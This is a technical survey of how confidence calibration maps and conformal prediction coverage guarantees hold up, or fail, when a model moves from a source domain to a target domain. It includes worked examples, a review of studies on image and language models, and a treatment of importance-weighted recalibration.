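# Transfer of confidence recalibration and coverage guarantees across domains

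## Calibration maps and coverage guarantees, and what they assume

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence scores after training, without changing the model. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that an answer is correct, and many models' raw scores are too high or too low. A calibrator, or calibration map, is a small function that converts raw scores into corrected ones. Practitioners fit it on labelled examples, which are questions paired with their correct answers. Conformal prediction addresses the same problem, also without changing the model. It keeps the raw scores and replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

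The labelled examples come from a distribution called the source domain, such as school exam questions or last spring's customer queries. The target domain is the distribution on which people then use the calibrator or prediction sets. If the two domains differ, either method can fail, and researchers who study calibration transfer look for ways to prevent this.

### Where a confidence score comes from

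A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the answer letter can serve as a confidence score with little extra computation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both this raw probability and the letter's share of the total probability on all valid letters, which excludes any probability the model assigns to blank space or to the opening words of an explanation. Both scores use only the first token, so neither measures the probability of an answer that the model reaches after a long chain of reasoning. For free-text answers, a common confidence score is the average log-probability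 per token.

One can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. They instructed each grader to output a single number between 0 and 1, took the first number in the reply, and entered 0.5 when the reply was malformed. This method works even when a company does not publish its model's token probabilities. Repeated sampling also works in that case. If the model is asked the same question ten times and seven replies agree, the confidence is 0.7. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) uses both methods for proprietary models and averages the stated number over several runs.

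Other methods combine verbalized confidence with token probabilities. One variant in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stops the model after the decimal point of its stated confidence, then averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by their token probabilities.

These scores are not interchangeable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that token log-probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence, a correlation of 0.23. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons that disagree about which kind of score is better calibrated. Tian and colleagues (2023) favoured stated numbers over sampled probabilities. In 2024, Ni and colleagues favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues favoured agreement among samples over stated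 numbers. The paper itself found that which score does better can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers. A calibrator is therefore specific to one model and one way of reading its confidence, even within a single domain.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the answers that receive confidence p are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

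In a slightly more complex example, a model answers 100 questions, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6. It gets 40 of the 0.9 group right, an accuracy of 0.8, so it is overconfident there. It gets 30 of the 0.6 group right, which matches its confidence, so it is calibrated on that group.

The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n answers into bins of similar confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

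ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here that is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0 = 0.05. Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, need no bins. If q is the confidence and y is the outcome (1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not), the Brier score is the average of (q − y)², and log loss is the average of −[y · ln q + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)]. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer at confidence 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, while the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1.

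A fourth quantity, AUROC, measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table compares the example's raw scores with a correction that changes 0.9 to 0.8 and with a constant score of 0.7 for every answer, which is the model's overall accuracy.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
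|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 | 0.62 |
| Corrected (0.8 and 0.6) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| Constant (0.7) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.50 |

The constant score has a perfect ECE but can't tell good answers from bad ones, and its Brier score and log loss are worse than those of the raw scores it replaced. Both are proper losses. Their expected value is lowest when the reported number is the true probability, so discarding useful information raises the loss. This is the reason to fit calibrators with a proper loss rather than ECE. Afrin and Shihab also rank their results by proper losses first and ECE second.

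AUROC is the same in the first two rows because it depends only on the order of the scores, which a strictly increasing calibrator never changes. A good AUROC on a new domain is therefore no evidence that the probabilities there are right.

Binned ECE is also unreliable on small samples, which matters for transfer because labelled target data is usually scarce. Afrin and Shihab split 24 test items per domain into four bins of six. They call their binned metrics noisy at this size and interpret them only in aggregate. If a perfectly calibrated model gave all its answers a confidence near 0.8, chance alone would put the observed accuracy in a bin of six 0.13 away from 0.8 on average, so the measured ECE would be about 0.13 even though the true error is zero. Using fewer, larger bins reduces this noise but lets overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration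 Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE on finite samples can overestimate or underestimate the true error, and that adding bins does not always help.

Errors that cancel within bins can hide severe miscalibration. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) construct a case in which the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, the label is 1 exactly when x lies in the middle half, and the model outputs (1 − ε)/2 + εx for a tiny ε, so all outputs are close to 0.5. With two bins that meet at 0.5, half the labels in each bin are 1, and the binned ECE is ε/4, which is nearly zero. But each output corresponds to a single x, whose label is certain, so the true ECE is 1/2. This example is artificial, but Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, raise the same problem with real calibration curves, whose shape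 changes with the type and number of bins, and some choices hide miscalibration.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias of binned expected calibration error (ECE) and the number of bins that minimises those bounds. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier. Most papers on transfer still report plain binned ECE, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

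### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. For a single confidence score s the equivalent formula is

q = σ(logit(s) / T),

where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) and σ is its inverse, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). There is one free parameter, and the fitting loss is log loss on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 lowers confidence: with T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. On a full set of logits the top answer stays the top answer, so accuracy does not change. (With more than two options, confidences can still change order between questions, because the new top probability depends on all the logits. The AUROC result covers calibrators that act on the single score.)

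Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

q = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Platt scaling is also fitted by minimizing log loss, and its map is strictly increasing when a is above 0. The example of the 100 answers shows what b adds. Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves all other scores either towards it or away from it. A T of about 1.58 corrects the 0.9 to 0.8, but also lowers the 0.6, which needed no correction, to 0.56. Platt scaling with a ≈ 0.55 and b ≈ 0.18 corrects the 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves the 0.6 unchanged.

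Isotonic regression fits the nondecreasing step function that minimises squared error (the Brier score) on the labelled data, without assuming a formula. The data determine how many steps there are and where they lie, so the number of parameters is not fixed in advance. The method can follow any increasing shape, but it needs more data. Its flat steps give different raw scores the same corrected value, so AUROC can change a little.

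Platt scaling dates from 1999 and isotonic calibration from 2002. Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling into use for calibration and knew of no earlier use for that purpose. They compared it with the alternatives on image and text classifiers of the time, measuring ECE over 15 bins. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, ECE was 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Results were closer on text, and on five-class movie-review sentiment isotonic regression had the lower ECE, 1.65% against 2.56% for temperature scaling.

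Matrix scaling, the most flexible method in the comparison, did worst. It applies a full linear transformation to the logits, which takes about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. All of these numbers come from test data drawn from the same distribution as the validation data, so they show that one parameter is often enough in-domain, but not whether its fitted value is right for other domains.

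### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. For a multiple-choice question a simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the option. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Its steps, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay them out, are these:

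1. Choose the miss rate α that is acceptable, for instance 0.1 for 90% coverage.
2. On n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training, compute the nonconformity score of the correct answer.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new question, put into the prediction set every candidate answer whose nonconformity score is at or below the threshold.

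Suppose there are nine calibration examples with scores of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, and a miss rate of 20% is acceptable. Then (9 + 1) · 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.8. An option enters the prediction set if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.8, which means its probability must be at least 0.2. If the model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 on a new question, the set contains A and B.

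The proof starts by adding the unknown score of the new question's correct answer to the nine known scores. If all ten come from the same source and are equally likely to appear in any order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The correct answer is in the set exactly when its score ranks among the first eight, which has probability 8/10. The argument uses n + 1 rather than n because the new example counts as one of the ten. For a 5% miss rate, the rule requires the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer. With nine examples, the same happens for any miss rate below 10%.

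The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If the model's probabilities are random noise, the prediction sets still contain the correct answer at the promised rate, but they have to be large to do so.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as test questions, so the coverage of any one threshold can be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of a single threshold's long-run coverage. For nine calibration scores and α = 0.2, it is a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with mean 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a true coverage of 65% would not be unusual. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, and they recommend using roughly that many examples.

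### Two promises, one assumption

A calibrator aims to output correct probabilities. If it succeeds, 80% of all answers that get a 0.8 are correct. The standard fitting procedures do not guarantee this for a finite sample, so one has to check the result on held-out labels.

Conformal sets have a coverage guarantee that holds for any sample size and any model, but it covers only marginal coverage, the rate averaged over all questions. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%. Sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B still meet a 90% guarantee.

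Both repairs depend on the calibration data resembling the data they are later applied to. Guo and colleagues state that they assume training, validation and test data come from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of calibration and test examples does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool, but a change of domain normally violates the condition. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that exchangeability fails when the calibration prompts come from one domain and the test prompts from another. Weighted versions of conformal prediction exist for this case.

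The calibrator and the conformal threshold from the running examples can both fail in a new domain. If answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 95% of the time there, the calibrator that maps 0.9 to 0.8 increases the error from 0.05 to 0.15, which is worse than no correction. If the model gives correct answers lower probabilities in the new domain, so that only 60% of them have a nonconformity score of 0.8 or less, the conformal threshold of 0.8 gives 60% coverage, and that figure can't be computed without labels from the new domain. How often these failures happen depends on what changes between source and target: the mix of questions, the share of correct answers, or the relation between a question and its answer.

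## Which kinds of distribution shift a calibration map survives

A map that is correct in the source domain is also correct in the target domain if answers with the same raw score are right equally often in both. With S for the raw score and Y = 1 for a correct answer, the condition is

P_target(Y = 1 | S = s) = P_source(Y = 1 | S = s)

for every score s that occurs in the target domain. How often each score occurs doesn't matter. Suppose a model gives many more low scores on the target questions, and answers with those scores are right as often as before. Its average accuracy falls, but the map still works. Scores that were rare or absent in the source data are a separate problem, because the fitted map is then an extrapolation.

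Checking the condition directly requires labelled answers from the target domain, and anyone who has enough of them can refit the calibrator instead. Without them, one has to assume how the domains differ, and the usual assumptions are covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, a company might fit a calibrator on customer questions that are mostly about billing and later receive mostly technical ones. The calibration map often becomes inaccurate after such a shift, even though the model is as good at each kind of question as it was before.

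Suppose a model answers questions on two topics, and that among its answers with a confidence of 0.8, 90% are right on topic A and 50% on topic B. If 75% of the source answers at this confidence are on topic A and 25% on topic B, their accuracy is 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.8, so a calibrator fitted on the source domain leaves the score unchanged. If the proportions are reversed in the target domain, accuracy is 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.6, and the confidence of 0.8 is 20 points too high.

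The accuracy at a given score is the average accuracy over all inputs that get that score, weighted by how common each input is. Covariate shift changes these weights. The calibration map stays valid if the mix of inputs behind each score stays the same, or if all inputs with the same score are equally likely to get a correct answer. The second condition requires the raw score to capture everything about the input that predicts correctness, which real models rarely come close to doing.

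Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, demonstrated this failure on synthetic data. They drew source and target points in a plane from two Gaussian distributions with different covariances. The probability of a positive label depended only on the horizontal coordinate, in the same way for both domains. They trained a small neural network on a limited source sample, so that its probabilities deviated from the true ones, then corrected it with isotonic regression on source data. Among source points with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive, as calibration requires. Among target points in the same band, nearly 100% were positive. The correction made calibration on the target worse. They note that the network would have been calibrated in both domains if it had learned the true relationship.

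In their other example, they adapted a small image classifier from one handwritten digit dataset to another with a method that uses unlabelled target images. The classifier reached 70% accuracy on the target, but it was still miscalibrated there after temperature scaling on source validation data. Adapting a model to a new domain therefore doesn't remove the need to adapt its calibrator.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies models that interpret another language model's internal activations, gives a language-model example of hidden topics. The task involved 20 secret words. When fitted on a random half of the samples and tested on the other half, all four calibrators brought ECE close to zero for almost every confidence score, including scores that carried very little information. Fitting on 10 words and testing on the other 10 was harder, even with the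 same task and models, because some words are more difficult than others and the difficulty of the first 10 only partly predicts that of the other 10.

Differences in accuracy between topics also cause miscalibration, even when the calibration data includes every topic. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces a family of language models that output decision probabilities in a single pass, reports a pooled ECE of 0.28% after one global temperature correction, but ECE within each domain was between 1.1% and 4.0%. General decisions were still overconfident by 1.4 points, while medical and financial ones had become underconfident by 1.1 and 2.0 points, and these errors cancelled in the shared bins. The gaps are small compared with others in this literature, but the pooled figure applies only to one mix of domains, so someone with mainly financial questions would see an error close to the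 financial one. The paper recommends separate temperatures where the domain is known at the time of use.

Covariate shift can at least be corrected in principle, by weighting each source example by how much more common its input is in the target than in the source and then refitting the map. These weights are difficult to estimate.

### Label shift

Under label shift, the label frequencies change while the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. The standard example is a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital where the disease is more common but looks the same. For a calibrator of language-model answers, the label is whether the answer is correct, so the frequency that changes is the model's accuracy.

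Let π be the overall share of correct answers (the base rate) and q the true probability that an answer with score s is correct. Bayes' rule in odds form gives

q / (1 − q) = [P(s | correct) / P(s | incorrect)] · π / (1 − π)

Label shift leaves the ratio in square brackets unchanged. Writing the equation once for each domain and dividing one by the other therefore removes it:

q_target / (1 − q_target) = q_source / (1 − q_source) · [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)]

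Suppose a calibrated score is 0.8 in the source, and the base rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The source odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The base-rate odds fall from 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 to 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, so the correction multiplies the source odds by 0.286. The new odds are 4 · 0.286 ≈ 1.14, and the corrected probability is 1.14/2.14 ≈ 0.53. The same correction turns 0.5 into 0.22 and 0.95 into 0.84.

A change in the base rate therefore makes the source map wrong at every score strictly between 0 and 1, but adding a single constant on the logit scale, here ln 0.286 ≈ −1.25, corrects it everywhere. Platt scaling can absorb this constant in its parameter b, which temperature scaling lacks.

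The correction is valid only if correctness behaves like a label in the sense of the definition, which means that correct answers must have the same distribution of scores in the target as in the source, and so must incorrect ones. This would hold for a review queue that receives every wrong answer but only a random tenth of the right ones. It is much less plausible when accuracy falls because the questions are harder. Harder questions tend to lower the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the scores already reflect part of the fall in accuracy, and the odds formula would count that part twice. If the scores had adjusted fully, answers scored 0.8 would still be right 80% of the time, and the formula would wrongly reduce their scores to 0.53.

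A change in class frequencies doesn't guarantee the condition either. Suppose an image classifier scores its correct answers near 0.95 on cats and near 0.6 on lynxes. If the target has more lynxes, correct answers will score lower on average, even though cats and lynxes look the same as before. This is label shift with respect to the animal but not with respect to correctness. Text domains also seem to differ in more than the base rate. When Afrin and Shihab applied a correction of this type to language-model graders, it worked on simulated label shift but made results worse when applied between real tasks.

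### Conditional shift

Conditional shift is a change in the probability of the label given the input. Label shift also changes this probability, but only through the base-rate factor, so people usually reserve "conditional shift" for changes that no single factor describes. For example, the correct answer to a question about who holds an office can change after an election, while the model still gives the old answer with the same confidence.

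A change in the grading rule has the same effect. For summarization, one of their eight tasks, Afrin and Shihab counted a summary as correct if it overlapped enough with a reference summary, and used a small language model to grade borderline cases. When they used the overlap threshold alone, only 32.5% of the labels stayed the same. The questions, answers and confidence scores were identical under both rules, but a calibrator fitted to one set of labels would have been badly wrong on the other. This matters because calibration studies often compare domains with different grading rules, such as exact match for arithmetic and unit tests for code.

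Reweighting the source inputs doesn't help here, because weights change how much each input counts but not how often the answer to it is correct. Suppose that at confidence 0.8, topics A and B are both right 80% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target. Any weighted average of the source accuracies is still 80%, so no choice of weights gives 50%. With the earlier accuracies of 90% and 50%, some set of weights might happen to give the right figure, but identifying it would require target labels. Weighting each combination of input and correctness separately would work, but computing those weights also requires the missing target labels.

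A calibration map can survive conditional shift if the model gets better on some inputs and worse on others with the same score, so that accuracy at that score stays the same. There is no general reason to expect the changes to cancel this way.

### What accuracy and unlabelled data can tell you

Comparing a model's accuracy in the two domains is an unreliable test of whether the map transfers, because an accuracy gap indicates calibration error only to the extent that mean confidence has not moved with accuracy. Afrin and Shihab derive this from a lower bound on calibration error, which they measure as ECE without bins. The error can never be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence, because an average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. In the two-topic example, mean confidence at the 0.8 level stays at 0.8 while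 accuracy falls to 0.6, so the error must be at least 0.2. If mean confidence had also fallen to 0.6, this bound would be zero.

The absence of a gap proves nothing, and Afrin and Shihab show this with a small construction. Let the score be 0.25 or 0.75, each half the time, and let the scores be calibrated in the source, so that the map makes no change. Then consider two target domains with the same distribution of scores:

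| Domain | Accuracy at score 0.25 | Accuracy at score 0.75 | Overall accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Target A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Target B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 1/2 |

Both targets have the same accuracy as the source, so the accuracy gap is zero for each. The map is perfect for target A but wrong by 50 points at both scores for target B. Target B is an extreme case because the model is right less often there when it is more confident. In a milder target, where answers are right half the time at either score, accuracy is still 50% and the calibration error is 1/4.

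Their other result is that no method using labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration on the target without assumptions about how correctness relates to the inputs there. To prove this, suppose that all target inputs are identical and get the same score, and that the answers are right with probability 1/4 in one possible world and 3/4 in another. The unlabelled data is the same in both worlds, so any method outputs the same number q in both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, at least one of these errors is 1/4 or more. The best choice is q = 1/2, which gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both worlds.

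This worst-case result doesn't mean that unlabelled methods always fail. Assuming covariate shift or label shift can rule out one of the two worlds, and experience with other domains might make one of them much more likely. The unlabelled target data can't confirm such an assumption, but even a few labels can. In this example, guessing the world from the majority among ten labelled answers would be right about 95% of the time.

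### Image classifiers under shift

It is well established that calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift, and papers usually cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for this. More recent work on images has looked in detail at the separate question of whether a calibrator fitted on the source still helps.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They fitted several calibrators on a tenth of the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested the calibrators on the remaining images, on versions with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five severities, and on two sets of new photographs. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure, and ImageNet-A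 consists of photographs that an older model misclassified.

The calibrators worked well on ordinary ImageNet images, where temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Under severe corruption, they sometimes made calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE above the uncorrected level by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the more flexible methods also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. ConvNeXt's calibrators helped on ImageNet-V2 but hurt on ImageNet-A, EVA's hurt on both, and those for ResNet and the Vision Transformer helped on both.

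The direction of the original error probably explains most of this. Hekler and colleagues found that the newer models are underconfident on ordinary images, and that distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in all the models. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.8 on the source data, so the calibrator raises 0.7 to 0.8. If accuracy on the target data falls to 0.7 while raw confidence stays the same, the raw score is correct and the calibrated score is 10 points too high. If the model is overconfident on the source data, the calibrator lowers its confidence. Shift makes the model more overconfident, so the old correction is too small but still useful.

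"Worse than none" compares a recalibrated model with its own raw scores, and some of those were very good. After calibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift. The pattern also depends on how the models were trained. When the group fine-tuned several of them on medical images and corrupted a set of skin photographs, calibration error again rose with classification error in both newer and older models.

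Isotonic regression and a spline method, which are more flexible than temperature scaling, beat it on ordinary ImageNet images. Their advantage shrank as the shift became more severe, and temperature scaling did better for the Vision Transformer at severity 5. A flexible map follows the source data more closely, including details that the target data doesn't share.

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration methods under realistic shifts, including new scanners, hospitals, staining protocols and locations, on eight classification tasks with 420 trained models. Recent methods designed for calibration under shift were not reliably better than simple ones. One, which adjusts the temperature for each image according to its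 distance from the calibration data, helped considerably on mammograms, did little on several tasks and made some results worse on tissue slides.

Adding a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration set did help. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a method built for the purpose. But calibration in the source domain often got worse, and Roschewitz and colleagues saw a trade-off between source-domain calibration and calibration under shift on five of the eight tasks. Such a trade-off follows from the transfer condition. If answers with the same score are right 80% of the time in one domain and 60% in the other, no single map of the score can be correct in both. When the group averaged the predictions of several models, the extra images no longer helped and often made calibration under shift worse.

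ECE can miss some of the damage. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted a temperature for each disease on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, and applied it to another, MIMIC-CXR. ECE improved in some cases and not in others. But confidence on wrong predictions rose systematically, because the fitted temperatures were below 1 and pushed all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. The ranking of patients was also worse on MIMIC-CXR, which no increasing calibrator can undo. For collapsed lungs, one model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.914 to 0.836, although the first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 202 X-rays.

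### Language models under shift

Language-model studies report similar failures, mostly on models much smaller than the current best ones. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reduced calibration error substantially within a dataset, and isotonic regression often needed as few as 50 labelled examples. Transfer between datasets and models depended on the pair of source and target, and it was often asymmetric, so a map could work in one direction and fail in the other.

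One possible cause of this asymmetry is that the datasets cover different ranges of scores. If one dataset has scores between 0.5 and 1 and another has only scores above 0.9, a map fitted on the first has data for every score in the second, but a map fitted on the second has no data below 0.9. A single successful transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence that transfer will work in the other.

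In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of the overconfidence of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on out-of-distribution questions. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison deserves some caution, but the partial improvement is consistent with the results for overconfident image classifiers. Afrin and Shihab had worse results with Platt scaling, which increased the Brier score of language-model graders, compared with their raw scores, in 34% of transfers between tasks.

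*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) evaluates a calibration method based on whether a model's repeated answers agree. One variant, which predicts this agreement from token probabilities, had a good ECE when calibration and test questions came from the same distribution, but did worse than raw token probabilities when transferred between maths datasets. The paper attributes this to the relation between token probability and agreement, which differs between datasets. Another variant, which learns to predict agreement, transferred better. Across groups of languages, the method had an ECE of 0.08, against 0.14 for raw token probabilities. Calibration can therefore transfer for language models, but good calibration in the source domain is a poor guide to which method will transfer.

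### Task difficulty

Target domains are often harder than the data used for calibration, and psychologists have long known that people's overconfidence grows with difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same hard-easy effect in 11 language models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' stated confidence, with no calibrator applied, averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

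These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the group built a test that varies little besides difficulty. It gives the model a person's sex and minimum age and asks for a guess at the age of death, along with the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability for any guess. For the 1-year range, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two ranges, while accuracy rose by 82. The group suggests that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

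The finding may not be new for AI systems, although they present it as new. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wen and colleagues in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident throughout.

The effect doesn't extend to every kind of hard question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 four-option questions. Fifty of these were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the rate for pure guessing, but the stronger ones were right far more often, so they were underconfident. With so few questions of this type, the size of the underconfidence is uncertain, but a rule that lowers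 confidence on all hard questions would have worsened calibration on these.

The hard-easy effect, where it occurs, doesn't rule out a transferable map. In the life-expectancy test, if every answer is scored at the average confidence for its difficulty level, Platt scaling with a ≈ 2.26 and b ≈ −0.76 would lower confidence on the hardest questions from 34.2% to 9.6% and raise it on the easiest from 80.5% to 92.0%, correcting both. The map would have to be fitted on both sets of questions, though. A temperature fitted on the easiest questions alone, T ≈ 0.58, would lower the 34.2% only to about 24%, still some 15 points too high.

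All this works only if the model's confidence falls as the questions get harder. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises per unit of difficulty in the same test. The increase averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. For Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, it was 0.996, so its stated confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with difficulty. When that model states 80%, its answer may be very likely right or almost certainly wrong, and no function of the score alone can separate the two cases.

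## Reweighting labelled source data to match the target domain

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs that receive each confidence score. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to labelled source examples whose inputs are more common in the target domain. The method needs inputs from the target domain but not their labels.

### The weighted loss

Let p_s(x) and p_t(x) be the probabilities of an input x in the source and target domains, and let ℓ be a calibrator's loss on one answer, such as log loss. The expected loss in the target domain is

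E_target[ℓ] = Σₓ p_t(x) · Σ_y P_t(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

Covariate shift means that P_t(y | x) equals P_s(y | x). Substituting this, and multiplying and dividing by p_s(x), gives

E_target[ℓ] = Σₓ p_s(x) · [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] · Σ_y P_s(y | x) · ℓ(x, y) = E_source[w(X) · ℓ]

where w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x) is the density ratio, or importance weight. The division is only possible with overlap, which means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If both conditions hold, the calibrator that minimises the weighted loss on the source distribution also minimises the ordinary loss on the target. Afrin and Shihab add that the score must be a fixed function of the input, which has to include the random seed if the model samples its answers.

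Among the two-topic example's answers with a confidence of 0.8, topic A (90% accuracy) makes up 75% in the source and 25% in the target, and topic B (50% accuracy) makes up the rest. The weight is therefore 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for topic A and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for topic B, and the weighted accuracy is

0.75 · 1/3 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 3 · 0.5 = 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.6

The weighted source accuracy of 0.6 is the accuracy on the target, calculated from source labels alone. If every answer has a confidence score of 0.8 and each question has two options, the weighted log loss is lowest at T = logit(0.8) / logit(0.6) ≈ 3.4, the temperature that lowers the score to 0.6. Without weights, the fitted temperature would be 1.

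Weighting makes the labelled sample less informative. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information. Out of 100 labelled answers in the example, 75 have a weight of 1/3 and 25 have a weight of 3. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 233, so the effective sample size is about 43. Most of the estimate now depends on the 25 answers about topic B. In large samples the ESS is roughly n divided by the average squared weight over the source, so it shrinks as the domains move apart.

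### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the probability of every possible question in either domain. But the weights only require the ratio of two probabilities, and a domain classifier, a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, can estimate that. The full procedure for temperature scaling is:

1. Turn every source and target input into a vector, for instance with a late layer of the model or with word counts.
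2. Train a classifier on these vectors to output c(x), the probability that an input comes from the target.
3. Convert the output into a weight, ŵ(x) = (n_s / n_t) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target inputs in the classifier's training data.
4. Clip the largest weights at some ceiling, then divide all the weights by their mean.
5. Choose the T that minimises the weighted log loss on labelled source examples that played no part in training the model.

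The conversion in step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. With the same number of inputs from each domain, an ideal classifier outputs c = p_t / (p_t + p_s), so c / (1 − c) = p_t / p_s. In the two-topic example, this classifier would output 0.25 for topic A and 0.75 for topic B, which gives the weights 1/3 and 3.

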